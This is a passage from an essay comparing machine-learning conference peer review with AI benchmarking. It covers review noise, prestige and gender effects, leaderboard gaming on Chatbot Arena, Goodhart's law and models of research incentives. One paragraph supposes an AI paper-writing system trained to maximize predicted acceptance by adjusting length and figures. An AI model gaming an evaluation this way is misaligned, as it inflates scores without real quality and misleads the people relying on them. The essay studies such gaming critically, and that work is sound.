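Chen and colleagues used a more careful method and reached a different result. They took 5,313 ICLR papers from 2017 to 2022 with average ratings between 5 and 7, where the decision could go either way. They paired 1,585 papers from institutions in the top 30% with papers of nearly the same ratings, year, topic and text from lower-ranked institutions. Area chairs accepted 51.2% of the papers from the top institutions and 53.7% of the others. Among pairs with average ratings below 6, the rates were 15% and 21%.

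Area chairs may have held papers from prestigious institutions to a higher standard, or the other papers may have had merits that the ratings missed. Reviewers may also have recognised the authors and rated their papers too highly, in which case the area chairs were correcting for it. The study can't rule this out, because it treats the ratings as given. Still, its results make it unlikely that area chairs were strongly biased towards prestigious institutions, at least among borderline papers.

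Authors can reveal their identity by posting a paper online before review. Tran and colleagues found a large advantage for papers from Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Cornell that had been posted early. Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2023) studied ICLR from 2018 to 2022, using citations to adjust for paper quality. They found at most a small effect of early posting, and it did not differ significantly between more and less prestigious authors. Their study is better evidence because it covers more years and doesn't depend on picking out three universities after seeing the results.

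Reviewers can also favour papers for reasons unrelated to prestige. *Cite-seeing and Reviewing* (2022) found that submissions to ICML 2020 and to a 2021 conference on economics and computation received higher scores from reviewers whose work they cited. The effect was large enough to matter to a paper's chances of acceptance.

The evidence on gender is weaker. Tran and colleagues found that ICLR 2020 accepted 23.5% of papers with a woman as first author, compared with 27.1% for men. Differences in research topic did not explain the gap, and area chairs treated papers by men and women alike when the ratings were the same. But only about 270 papers had women as first authors, and a gap this size could easily arise by chance. The papers by women had more citations on average, 6.2 compared with 4.4, which would fit with reviewers underrating them. These were early counts, though, and one or two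 popular papers could have produced the difference.

### Is quality one thing?

All these comparisons treat quality as a single scale, but reviewers may not. *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (2025) found that a reviewer's overall rating correlated most strongly with their score for the paper's contribution, followed by soundness. In Hoepner and colleagues' larger collection of reviews, overall ratings most closely matched the scores for impact and clarity. Two reviewers can agree that a paper is sound but unexciting and give it different ratings because they weigh those qualities differently.

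NeurIPS 2014 reviewers answered a separate question about whether a paper could have a major impact, and their answers correlated with the citations of accepted papers at 0.16. Their confidence in their own reviews correlated more strongly, at 0.25, although that question was not about the paper's merits. Cortes and Lawrence suggested that reviewers feel more confident about clearly written papers, and that other researchers cite such papers more. They recommended that conferences score clarity, rigour, significance and originality separately and decide openly how to combine the scores.

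Co-authors don't seem to share a single scale either, even when asked only about scientific contribution. In a survey by Rastogi and colleagues, co-authors disagreed about the order of their joint papers about a third of the time, compared with half if they had been guessing. That rate corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5 between two co-authors' opinions, compared with about 0.34 for two independent reviewers. The gap is fairly small, even though co-authors have spent months on the work and reviewers a few hours. Some of the disagreement between reviewers must therefore come from real differences over what makes a paper good, which more time per review wouldn't remove.

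## How far is judging researchers like benchmarking AI models?

A company that picks an AI model by its benchmark score and one that hires a researcher for her NeurIPS papers both rely on a limited test, because neither can observe how good its choice will be at future work. Machine learning researchers have studied how benchmarks mislead people, and some of their findings also apply to conference acceptances. The table compares the two practices.

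| Benchmarking a model | Judging a researcher | Likeness | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Paper | Partial | Each is one item in a small sample of what the model or person can do, but authors pick their own |
| Answer key | Committee decision | Superficial | A key exists before anyone answers, while a committee forms its opinion afterwards |
| Wrong labels | Review noise | Partial | Both limit what a score can reveal, but wrong labels are the same for every model |
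| Leaderboard | CSRankings | Partial | Both rank by a proxy, but CSRankings adds up successes and ignores failures |
| Many tries | Resubmission | Exact | Outsiders see the success and not the tries behind it |
| Training on the test | Writing for reviewers | Partial | Both can raise the score without the quality, but writing for reviewers can also improve the paper |

If 5% of the labels in a photograph benchmark are wrong, even a perfect model scores 95%, and running the test again reproduces the same mistakes. Noisy reviews are different because a new committee makes new mistakes. At NeurIPS, it would replace about half of the accepted papers. The closest match for wrong labels is a prejudice that a whole field shares, since a new committee would have it too.

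A ranking's formula affects how easily people can climb it. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) proves that training a model to top a leaderboard is NP-hard under some ways of combining tasks, such as giving points for a model's place on each one, so no known method finds the answer efficiently in every case. A department can climb CSRankings without solving a hard problem like this, because the ranking uses a geometric mean, which makes a new paper raise the department's score most in an area where it has few.

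### Twenty-seven private tries

Some leaderboards have no answer key. On Chatbot Arena, a user types a question, two unnamed models answer, and the user votes for the better answer. A statistical method turns the votes into scores, on a scale where a model 100 points ahead of another should beat it about 64% of the time.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined data from 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models. They found that some companies privately tested several versions of a model and published only the score of the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. According to the paper's NeurIPS abstract, the model that followed these tests entered the public ranking in second place.

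This inflates scores because every score includes some luck. If a company tests N versions with the same true ability, each observed score is that ability plus a random error, and the company publishes the largest:

published score = max(s₁, s₂, …, s_N)

The average of the largest is higher than the average of any single score, and the gap grows with N.

Singh and colleagues submitted one model twice under different names. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

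Arena, which runs the leaderboard, replied that the two copies' error ranges overlapped, so the experiment showed only ordinary statistical noise. It estimated that choosing the best of 50 versions adds about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that this advantage disappears as new users vote on the released model. It also said that any company could test as many versions as the site had capacity for. Both sides had an interest in the outcome, since Arena was defending its own leaderboard and several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which had models on it.

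Arena is right that the 17-point gap was noise, but picking the best of many versions turns noise into a higher score. The error ranges were about 21 points either way. If those are 95% ranges, two identical models would differ by about 12 points on average, and the best of 27 identical models would score about 21 points above its true level. Arena's estimate is lower, probably because more votes make the errors smaller. The simulations by Singh and colleagues are less reliable. They put the gain at about 100 points for 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. Arena also pointed out that the result depends on how much the simulated versions vary, which the researchers chose.

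A CV has the same problem because it leaves out rejections. It is worse for an employer than for someone using a leaderboard, because Arena keeps collecting votes on a model after its release, which shrinks the part of its score that came from luck. Conferences don't review accepted papers again to remove the ones that got in by luck.

Some selection is useful, though. Arena argued that a good benchmark should help a company find its best model, and Singh and colleagues' second pair may really have differed in quality. Similarly, a researcher who abandons a weak project shows good judgement, and one who revises a rejected paper may send a better one to the next conference.

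### A race that never settles

Models can also improve at a test without improving at much else. When Singh and colleagues trained a model on conversations from Chatbot Arena, its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but it improved little on other tasks. Arena objected that the related test used 500 fixed questions and a language model as the judge, so the result might not apply to its own leaderboard. Singh and colleagues also estimated that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the Arena data that developers could train on, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, together received about 30%.

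Researchers use the term *training on the test task* for training a model on the kind of question in a benchmark and the way answers are scored, even without seeing the questions in advance. Authors do something similar when they learn which experiments reviewers usually ask for and include them before submitting. A student in a large laboratory, whose colleagues have read hundreds of reviews, can learn this much faster than a student working alone.

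Why do developers do this when everybody knows that it makes scores less informative? Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026), in *Leaderboard Incentives*, modelled it as a game. A benchmark designer first announces how the test will work. Each developer i then has a model with a true capability θᵢ, which the designer can't see, and chooses how much effort eᵢ to spend on training for the test. Effort raises the score but by less and less, and a developer's payoff is the reward for its rank minus the cost of the effort:

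payoff = R(rank) − c(eᵢ)

The outcome is stable if no developer could do better by changing its effort alone, which economists call a Nash equilibrium. Chen, Zhang and Hardt proved that in any stable outcome the ranking is correct and nobody trains for the test. But there is no stable outcome if, for any two neighbours in the ranking, overtaking costs less than the higher place is worth:

c(effort needed to overtake) < R(higher place) − R(lower place)

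Suppose company A has a slightly better model than company B, first place is worth $10 million more than second, and B could overtake A by spending $1 million on training for the test. B spends the money, A spends a little more to retake the lead, and B responds. Eventually catching up would cost B more than first place is worth, so B stops spending. A's extra spending is then wasted, so A stops too, which gives B a reason to start again.

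The rewards determine where competition is strongest. If only first place is rewarded, competition is strongest at the top. If the first k models all get the same reward, it is strongest around place k, because moving from tenth to ninth gains nothing when the top 50 all win.

Conferences resemble this last case, since an accepted paper adds a line to its authors' CVs and a rejected one adds nothing. The game therefore predicts that authors whose papers are near the threshold will spend the most time on pleasing reviewers. Outstanding papers don't need that effort, and it would be wasted on hopeless ones.

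Real authors probably behave differently because reviews are noisy, and Chen, Zhang and Hardt left noise for future work. At ICLR 2025, the average of a paper's four or so ratings had a random error of about 0.7 points, judging by how much ratings of the same paper varied. Suppose ICLR accepted every paper whose average rating was above a fixed threshold, and polishing could raise a paper's expected rating by 0.2 points without improving the research. Polishing would then raise the chance of acceptance from 50% to 61% for a paper with an expected rating at the threshold, and from 8% to 13% for a paper one point below it. Without noise, polishing would help only papers no more than 0.2 points below the threshold.

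Noise therefore gives many more authors a reason to polish their papers. Authors also overrate their chances (the median estimate among NeurIPS 2021 authors was 70%), so even those with weak papers may think they are close to acceptance. Nearly everyone probably spends a limited amount of time on polish, and because the number of acceptances hardly changes, most of the advantage cancels out.

The model also assumes that effort spent on the test is wasted, which is only partly true of papers. An extra experiment that a reviewer would have demanded may convince other readers too, while an equation added to look rigorous won't help anyone.

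Competing for the same score could also make researchers more alike. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) finds that a common benchmark can steer rival developers towards the same capabilities, although earlier work showed that competition can encourage them to specialise. This effect should be weaker for researchers, who can choose among many conferences, but a list such as CSRankings reduces that choice.

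### Where the comparison fails

All models on a benchmark answer the same questions, while each author picks a research question, a method and a conference. Two researchers with three accepted papers each may therefore have passed tests of very different difficulty. But choosing a good question is a large part of being a good researcher, so a conference can reward an ability that a fixed set of tasks leaves out.

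Reviewers often compete with the authors they review. A reviewer may have a submission at the same conference, or be working on the same idea and hoping to publish it first. Rejecting one paper out of 20,000 hardly improves the reviewer's own chances, so the risk of unfair reviews is probably greatest in small subfields, where the same few people review one another. Benchmarks usually avoid this with an answer key, but those that use one language model to judge another have a similar problem.

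A good benchmark score doesn't lower anyone else's score, so a benchmark can record progress when every model improves. NeurIPS accepted about a quarter of submissions in both 2021 and 2025, but these figures don't show whether research got better in between. An acceptance shows at most how a paper compared with others submitted around the same time. An employer comparing someone who published in 2014 with someone who published in 2025 is comparing people whose papers were judged against different sets of submissions.

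The biggest difference is that acceptance changes the researcher, while topping a leaderboard doesn't improve a model's abilities. In the ICLR study of careers, having a first paper accepted raised an author's chance of working at a top company a year later by 2 to 3 percentage points. The new job may bring better colleagues and more computing power, which could lead to better papers.

A company does benefit when its model scores well, however. Arena shows the best models to users more often, and Singh and colleagues found that models from Google and OpenAI took part in up to 34% of a day's contests. Those companies then had more data for training the next model. Early success can therefore lead to later success for both companies and researchers, but a tester can keep a model unchanged and check whether its score predicts how useful it is, which is impossible with a researcher. If committees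 accepted papers at random, the lucky authors would still get better jobs, and their acceptances would seem to have predicted their success.

### Which benchmark remedies would work for researchers?

Error bars are the easiest remedy to transfer. Arena publishes a range with each score, and an employer could estimate one for a researcher. Someone with three acceptances from eight submissions has an acceptance rate of 37.5%, but the 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate runs from about 9% to 76%. The employer would need to know about the five rejections to calculate this. Singh and colleagues recommended that Arena permanently publish every score, including those of private versions. ICLR similarly publishes the review scores of papers it rejects.

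*Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues, NeurIPS 2026) analyses a tester who knows only some of the tasks that matter to society. If the tester publishes the tasks, developers have no reason to train for anything else. If the tester secretly draws a task at random, developers do best to prepare for everything that might come up. How well this works depends on the developers' guesses, because they won't prepare for a task they don't expect.

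A single random task also gives a noisy score. With k tasks, the variance of the score is roughly σ²/k, where σ² is the variance between tasks, so more tasks make it more reliable. But developers learn from each round what kinds of tasks the tester uses. Under Truong and colleagues' assumptions, the limit on the resulting loss to society after t rounds is proportional to

kt / (kt + F)

where F is the number of possible tasks. With 100 possible tasks and ten in each round, the limit reaches half its maximum after ten rounds. The tester can prevent this only by continually adding new kinds of tasks.

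Peer review is already a hidden test of this kind, since authors don't know who their reviewers will be. That should encourage them to write for a broad range of experts. But three reviewers are a small sample, which is the weakness Truong and colleagues describe. Authors also learn what reviewers want, especially at ICLR, where anyone can read years of old reviews. If they conclude that reviewers want a familiar method with slightly better results, hiding the reviewers' names won't make them attempt anything bolder.

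Leaked questions are less of a problem for conferences than for benchmarks. In *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*, Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025), who worked on the competition site Kaggle, argued that testers should treat a test as leaked as soon as anyone shares it online or sends it to a model. Leaks can be subtle. In a Kaggle competition to find artificial alien signals in radio telescope data, the organisers had stored the fake signals with a different numerical precision from the background, which was enough to tell them apart. Sculley and colleagues wanted a steady supply of new tasks in place of fixed benchmarks, and conferences already have one because they get new papers every year.

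A list of conferences is much harder to retire than a worn-out benchmark. A benchmark wears out when the best models all score about the same and tiny gains change the ranking. Chen, Zhang and Hardt gave MMLU, a long-used set of multiple-choice questions, as an example. Ratings at ICLR became similarly bunched, and by 2025 six in ten were a 5 or a 6. Developers can move to a new benchmark in weeks, but a doctoral student has spent years working towards papers at particular conferences. Dropping the list would punish the people who had followed the rules. Reusing an old test may also do less harm than people expect. Sculley and colleagues noted that when researchers built a new test set for ImageNet, an image benchmark, models ranked in nearly the same order as on the original, which thousands of papers had used.

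Chen, Zhang and Hardt favour another remedy, *tune-before-test*. The tester gives every model the same small amount of training on the task before scoring it, so that extra preparation makes little difference. They tried this with five sizes of one model on a test of common sense. Without it, one of the models needed only 18 extra training steps to overtake the next. After the tester gave each model 3,000 steps, overtaking took at least 384,668. The last number comes from extending fitted curves far beyond the data, so only its rough size is meaningful.

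The equivalent for authors would be to give everyone equally good help with writing and presentation. Language models may already be doing some of this, since any author can now get fluent English and tidy structure at almost no cost. Reviewers would then learn less from polish and have to judge the research itself, which takes longer.

### Where the two kinds of test meet

The two systems also affect each other. A machine learning paper that proposes a new method usually reports that it beats older methods on a benchmark, and a busy reviewer can take in a table of scores much faster than an unfamiliar idea. A flawed benchmark, or a lucky score picked from many runs, can therefore help a paper get accepted, and the acceptance then goes on the author's CV. The value of research without a benchmark is harder to show. Konan and colleagues give the example of interpretability, the study of how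 models work internally.

Developers have also started using acceptance to test AI systems. Sakana AI built The AI Scientist with researchers at three universities and institutes. The system comes up with a research idea, runs the experiments and writes the paper. Its developers sent three of its papers to a workshop at ICLR 2025, with the organisers' cooperation. According to The Decoder's *AI-generated paper passes peer review before planned withdrawal*, one paper received an average review score of 6.33, just above the workshop's threshold, and the developers withdrew it as planned. *Nature* published an account of the system in March 2026. The Vector Institute's *The AI Scientist* (2026) describes the accepted paper as the first written entirely by AI to pass formal peer review.

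This result is a weak measurement for the same reasons that a single acceptance is weak evidence about a person. A workshop has a lower bar than the main conference, and none of the three papers met the main conference's standard. With three tries, even a system whose papers each had a 30% chance would get at least one accepted about two times in three. The result is also old. Scripps AI Enablement's *AI Scientist (Sakana)* notes that the *Nature* paper linked paper quality to the underlying model's ability, and the models of late 2026 are far stronger than those of early 2025. A developer repeating the test today could submit hundreds of papers, so the result would be informative only if the developer reported every submission.

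Konan and colleagues trained their PaperScorer models to predict the committee's decision, using about 25,000 ICLR submissions, half accepted and half rejected. The best model used images of the pages as input and predicted correctly about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

No model could reach 100% accuracy, because the decisions are partly random. Konan and colleagues estimated the limit by assuming that each paper has its own probability p of acceptance. From the NeurIPS experiments, they took an average p of 0.26 and a disagreement rate of 0.23, which equals the average of 2p(1 − p). They then calculated that a perfect predictor would be right about 80% of the time on a set split evenly between accepted and rejected papers. PaperScorer is about 60% of the way from guessing to this rough limit.

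A much simpler model got 61% using only features such as the paper's length and its numbers of figures and references, which is over a third of the way. Longer papers with more figures may well be better, so this doesn't prove that reviewers are superficial. In another test, Konan and colleagues shrank ten pages into a single image, in which a similar model could read only about 30% of the text. Accuracy fell by just 2.2 points. They suspect that a paper's overall look carries much of the information, but they couldn't separate the look from the text that was still legible. The versions they used could also include changes that authors had made in response to reviews.

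PaperScorer would be a poor substitute for a committee. At ICLR's real acceptance rate, only 47% of the papers it marks as acceptances are accepted, although 82% of those it marks as rejections are rejected. It looks better at predicting citations. Its scores for ICLR 2025 papers correlated with later citations at about 0.25, the same as human ratings, though the sample was small and covered only one year.

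Authors could use a predictor like this as a private leaderboard, scoring 27 versions of a paper and submitting the best, as Meta did with its models. An AI system that writes papers could be trained to maximize their predicted chance of acceptance, which would literally be training on the test. It might first learn to adjust a paper's length and figures.

Mathematicians have raised the same worry about a different proxy, solving problems. On September 11, 2026, three days after OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, 25 winners of the Fields Medal published a joint declaration. In *25 Fields-Medaillen gegen das Benchmark-Rennen*, Cornelißen (2026) quotes them as calling the use of mathematical problems as a benchmark "detrimental to the science of mathematics". They wrote that solving problems was "only a tool and proxy" for understanding, and that famous problems had been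 good milestones because whoever solved one had usually found a new method along the way. In *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion of their discipline*, Howlett (2026) reports that the medallists saw this as part of a broader issue affecting other sciences.

More than 7,000 people signed the declaration within a week, but not everyone agreed with it. Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026) includes a reply from Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind. He accepted that the value of mathematics lies in understanding but argued that what counts as understanding has always changed. He wrote that mathematicians may need to work together to interpret an AI's proof, as they already do with some very long human proofs.

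Nguyen's answer may be right for mathematics, where other people can study a proof and gain the understanding later, but it doesn't help an employer. An accepted paper used to be evidence of its author's ability partly because writing one took that ability, just as solving a famous problem took insight. If an AI system did most of the work, the paper may be just as useful to its readers, but it is weaker evidence of the ability the company is hiring for.

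## Why would rewarding acceptances change how research is done?

Employers count acceptances to find good researchers, but this also gives every researcher a reason to collect them. Several theories explain how this could change the research itself, either because researchers respond deliberately to the reward or because standards fall even though everybody is honest. Each theory has a weak point when applied to conferences, and whether the predicted harm has occurred is a separate question.

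### Goodhart and Campbell

Charles Goodhart stated his law in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes his claim that a regular pattern in the data "will tend to collapse" when someone puts pressure on it to control something. *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) credits a 1997 work by Strathern with the more familiar wording, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

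The American psychologist Donald Campbell made a broader claim in a 1976 essay, reprinted as Campbell (2011). He wrote that the more people use a number to make social decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will corrupt the activity it is supposed to monitor. One of his examples was police departments judged by the share of crimes they solved. Some officers corrupted the number by not recording complaints until they had solved them. The measure also corrupted justice, because some burglars got lighter sentences for confessing to other unsolved burglaries, including, it seemed, ones they had not committed.

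Campbell's law predicts that rewarding conference acceptances will make acceptance counts less useful to employers for judging researchers, and will also make research worse. The first effect could occur without the second. For example, if every author hired an editor, reviewers could infer less about an author from good writing, but the research would be as good as before.

Campbell admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal, and neither he nor Goodhart said how much pressure it takes to spoil a measure. Campbell did argue that safeguards may not be enough to offset the pressure. In Chicago, elaborate precautions protected the vote count and very few protected the census, yet people trusted the census more. He thought they were right, because jobs and power depended on votes and, until recently, very little had depended on the census.

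### Four ways a measure can fail

Manheim and Garrabrant divided Goodhart's law into four variants, which they called regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. All four apply to acceptances.

*Regressional* failure comes from noise. Anyone who selects for a high score also selects for lucky errors in the score. If ρ is the share of the variation in ratings that reflects the reviewers' shared opinion, and both the shared opinion and the errors follow a normal distribution, then

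expected quality above average = ρ × rating above average

If half of a rating is individual opinion, as Cortes and Lawrence estimated, the correlation between reviewers (ρ) is 0.5. A paper that one reviewer rates 2 points above average is then probably only 1 point above average in the quality that reviewers agree on. If three reviewers' ratings average 2 points above, the estimate rises to 1.5 points. The 2014 experiment implies a lower correlation, about 0.29, which reduces the three-reviewer estimate to 1.1 points.

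Manheim and Garrabrant consider this variant unavoidable, since no measure is exact. But according to *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of rational agents, it seems the easiest to beat, because anyone who knows ρ can correct for it as above. If all the papers have equally noisy ratings, the correction doesn't change their order, so the highest-rated paper is still the best choice. In *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a critic objected that noise didn't seem to be what the original law was about. The objection is fair, because noise misleads an employer even if no researcher has heard of the reward.

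*Extremal* failure occurs when a relationship that holds for ordinary values breaks down at very high ones. Among people who publish one to four papers a year, those who publish more may well be more able or diligent. Somebody who publishes 40 a year has about nine days for each, so the count mostly reflects the size of their group. It is hard to know where the relationship changes, because few researchers publish that much and an employer may never have compared them with the rest.

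Suppose a department notices that its best doctoral students usually graduate with two papers at selective conferences, and starts to require two papers from everyone. This risks *causal* failure, because the best students published as a result of their ability, and requiring papers doesn't by itself give other students that ability. Some will meet the requirement by joining a colleague's project or choosing an easy topic. But writing papers is also training, so the rule may make some students better researchers. Manheim and Garrabrant accept that this kind of intervention doesn't have to make things worse overall.

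*Adversarial* failure comes from people with goals of their own. Officials in French colonial Hanoi paid a bounty for rat tails, and the catchers cut off the tails and released the rats to breed. A researcher can likewise split one project into two papers and collect two rewards for the same findings. People who cite Goodhart's law usually mean something like this, but the category covers both a reviewer who rigs the bidding to help a friend and a student who adds an experiment because reviewers like experiments. A conference would want to treat these two very differently.

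Pursuing a measure too hard may be useless or harmful. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that which one happens depends on how often the gap between the measure and the goal is extremely large. If reviewers can overrate a bad paper only slightly, more pressure to get papers accepted should eventually stop helping. If a few worthless papers can get outstanding ratings, for example because their results are made up, strong selection could increasingly favour them. The theorem describes what happens as the pressure grows very large, and nobody knows how common such papers are.

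### Many middling papers

Raffel guessed that submissions fall into three groups: bad papers that any competent committee would reject, outstanding papers that any committee would accept, and a "messy middle" where the decision is close to a coin flip. Outstanding papers are rare, difficult and slow to write. The most direct way to get as many acceptances as possible, as Raffel described it, is therefore to write many papers for the middle group and resubmit each one until it gets in.

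If a paper has a 25% chance at each conference, the chance that at least one of four conferences accepts it is

1 − 0.75⁴ = 0.68

Suppose a researcher can spend a year on either one outstanding paper with a 90% chance of acceptance or four middling papers with a 25% chance each. If she submits each paper once, she can expect 0.9 acceptances from the first plan and 1.0 from the second, so the choice hardly matters. If she resubmits rejected papers, for up to four submissions each, the outstanding paper is almost certain to get in, but she can expect 2.7 acceptances from the four middling ones.

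Writing middling papers makes more work for reviewers. The four middling papers need about 11 submissions in total, or 33 reviews at three per submission, compared with three or four reviews for the outstanding paper. Raffel argued that this load leads to more middling papers. Reviewers with too many papers read them quickly and rely on crude signs of merit, such as whether a method beats the previous best result or the algorithm looks sophisticated. Decisions become more random, which makes it even more worthwhile to write middling papers and resubmit them.

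The 68% is calculated as if a paper had the same chance on every try, even after being rejected. In the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, a paper rejected by one committee had only a 15% chance of being accepted by the other. If the chance is 25% on the first try and 15% on each of the next three, the total falls to 54%, although revising the paper between tries should raise it again. Four middling papers would still bring about 2.2 acceptances, so the strategy still works.

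The bigger weakness is the assumption that employers only count acceptances. One outstanding paper can establish a researcher's reputation, and letters from people who know the work would mention it. The strategy works best where nobody reads the papers. Raffel also said that the popularity of machine learning was clearly a major reason for the growth in submissions, so the growth alone doesn't prove that researchers are following the strategy.

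### Rewarding one task out of two

Economists usually assume that people work harder at whatever earns a reward. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied what happens when a job includes several tasks and the employer can measure only some of them. They gave the example of paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores, which critics feared would lead teachers to drill the basic skills tested and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

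Holmstrom and Milgrom showed that the critics could be right. If tasks compete for the same time and attention, the case for rewarding one gets weaker as the others get harder to measure. In some cases the best contract is a fixed wage that ignores measured performance, even when the measure is good and people respond strongly to it.

Suppose that a researcher divides her week between submitting papers and checking results, which includes rerunning experiments, looking for bugs and testing whether other people's findings hold up. The university can count accepted papers, but it can't see the checking. Neither task is worth much without the other, so let the value of her work be

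value = √(hours on papers × hours on checking)

On a fixed salary, she enjoys her job enough to work 40 hours and doesn't mind how she divides them, so she splits them evenly between papers and checking, as the university prefers. The value of her work is √(20 × 20) = 20. When the university starts to reward acceptances, she works 50 hours and spends all of them on papers, which makes the value zero. If she still spends five hours on checking out of conscience, the value is √(45 × 5) = 15, which is 25% less than before even though she works 25% more hours.

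A noisy measure has another cost in their model. A person who dislikes uncertainty needs extra pay to accept a reward that depends on luck, and the extra amount is

½ × aversion to risk × (reward per paper)² × variance of the count

Doubling the reward therefore quadruples this cost. Acceptance decisions are noisy, so a department that makes careers depend heavily on them needs to offer something in return, or it will lose people who want more predictability.

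An employer can encourage checking either by rewarding it or by reducing the reward for papers. Holmstrom and Milgrom also found that it can help to give easily measured tasks to one person and the rest to another. A laboratory could employ someone on a fixed salary just to check results.

The argument is weaker if checking helps papers get accepted. A researcher who finds a bug before the deadline may avoid a rejection, so rewarding acceptances encourages some checking. But it gives researchers little reason to do checks that reviewers can't see, such as rerunning an experiment to find out whether the first result was luck, and no reason to check other people's work unless that leads to a paper.

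### Bad methods without bad intentions

Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The natural selection of bad science*, argued that methods can also get worse without any researcher responding to the reward, through a process like evolution. If less careful laboratories publish more, they train more of the students who go on to run laboratories, and those students keep the habits they learned. Careless methods can then spread without anyone cheating.

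They simulated 100 laboratories testing hypotheses, of which 10% were true. A laboratory could publish a new finding only if its test came out positive. Each laboratory had a power W, the chance of recognising a true hypothesis, and an effort e between 1 and 100. The chance of wrongly confirming a false hypothesis was

false positive rate = W / (1 + (1 − W) × e)

More effort made false positives rarer but slowed the work. A laboratory with effort e started a new study in each period with probability 1 − 0.2 × log₁₀(e). With W at 0.8, these formulas give the following results for 100 periods.

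| Effort | False positive rate | Studies | Published findings | Share of findings that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 5% | 62.5 | 7.8 | 36% |
| 15 | 20% | 76.5 | 19.9 | 69% |
| 1 | 67% | 100 | 68.0 | 88% |

The careless laboratory publishes nearly nine times as much as the careful one. It publishes 8 true findings to the careful laboratory's 5, but also 60 false ones.

In each period, one of the older laboratories closed and a new one copied the methods of a laboratory with high total rewards, making small random changes. All laboratories started with an effort of 75. Over a million periods, effort fell and false findings rose.

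Smaldino and McElreath then let laboratories repeat one another's studies. When a replication failed, the original laboratory lost 100 times what it had gained from publishing. Even when half of all studies were replications, effort still fell to the minimum, though more slowly. Some careless laboratories always escaped detection by luck, and these had the highest total gains, so they left the most successors.

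Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues (2023), in *Replication of the natural selection of bad science*, rebuilt the simulation from its written description and found that the original program had mistakenly ignored changes in each laboratory's rate of replication. In the corrected version, laboratories switched almost entirely to replication for a while, because replications were always publishable. Once their methods had become careless enough, new findings brought greater rewards and replication declined again. The main conclusion still held, and Smaldino and McElreath (2023) published a correction.

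Stewart and Plotkin (2020), in *The natural selection of good science*, disputed the claim that decline is inevitable. In the original model, laboratories pick hypotheses blindly. Stewart and Plotkin let laboratories use effort to choose better ones, by developing theory or reading earlier work, which raised the chance of testing a true hypothesis from 1% towards 25%. A slightly less careful laboratory then tests more false hypotheses, and because it still checks them fairly well, it rejects most of them and publishes less. Good habits can therefore persist. Giving every laboratory the better hypotheses regardless of effort didn't help, because effort no longer gave a laboratory any advantage.

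Bad habits can persist in their model too, and where a field ends up depends on where it starts. The good state is also fragile, since it lasts only because laboratories in the model change by small steps. A laboratory that dropped all its standards at once and reported every hypothesis as confirmed would still publish more than its careful rivals.

Smaldino, Turner and Contreras Kallens (2019), in *Open science and modified funding lotteries*, relaxed two of the original assumptions, that negative results are hard to publish and that reviewers never catch errors. This reduced the number of false findings in print but was less likely to improve laboratories' methods. Methods improved more reliably when funders also distributed money at random among applicants who met a standard of rigour.

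The model partly fits machine learning, where a false positive could be a new method that seems to beat an old one only because its developers tuned it more carefully or reported a lucky run. But the model assumes that a laboratory can publish every positive result, while NeurIPS rejects about three quarters of submissions. It also assumes that prolific publishers train the next generation, but many of the most prolific AI researchers seem to join companies, where they may train fewer students. Selection through students may therefore be weaker in machine learning than in psychology or medicine, the fields Smaldino and McElreath mostly had in mind. However, researchers can also copy successful people they have never worked for.

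### Why safe projects pay

A researcher can also do careful, honest work on questions that are too safe. Gross and Bergstrom (2024), in *Rationalizing risk aversion in science*, argued that some of this is unavoidable as long as science rewards results. Evaluators can't see how hard a researcher worked or how risky her project was. If she has nothing to show after two years, she may have tried something bold and been unlucky, or she may have done very little. Rewarding only researchers who publish gives everyone a reason to work, but it also discourages them from taking risks.

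In their numerical example, a project has a risk r between 0 and 1 and a researcher puts in effort e between 0 and 1. The chance of a publishable result is e(1 − r), and the average value of a publishable result is r, so riskier projects fail more often but matter more when they succeed. The expected contribution to science is

e × r × (1 − r)

A researcher's expected contribution is largest at full effort and r = 0.5, where it equals 0.25. A researcher who chooses r = 0.2 publishes 80% of the time instead of 50%, but has an expected contribution of only 0.16. If an employer counts publications and ignores their value, the researcher's best choice is r = 0, which guarantees a publication that is worth nothing.

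Gross and Bergstrom then asked which rewards researchers would choose for themselves. A planner who cared most about progress could raise the contribution to 0.25 by rewarding major discoveries very generously and minor ones little. Researchers would dislike this, since a run of bad luck could end a career. They would be better off under a more even system, but they would take fewer risks and work somewhat less hard, and the contribution would fall by nearly a fifth, to about 0.203.

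So a cautious field isn't necessarily badly designed. But counting acceptances is a cruder reward than either system in the example, because it treats minor and major papers alike. Employers who also consider citations or recommendation letters partly correct for this.

Gross and Bergstrom's proof that researchers take too little risk covers only the case where effort changes the chance of publishing but not the value of what gets published. They found the same result in a richer example but couldn't rule out exceptions. They also assumed that all researchers are alike and that each has a single project. Real researchers can work on a safe project and a risky one at the same time, which reduces the problem more for a professor with ten students than for a student who needs two papers to graduate.

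### When authors and reviewers adapt to each other

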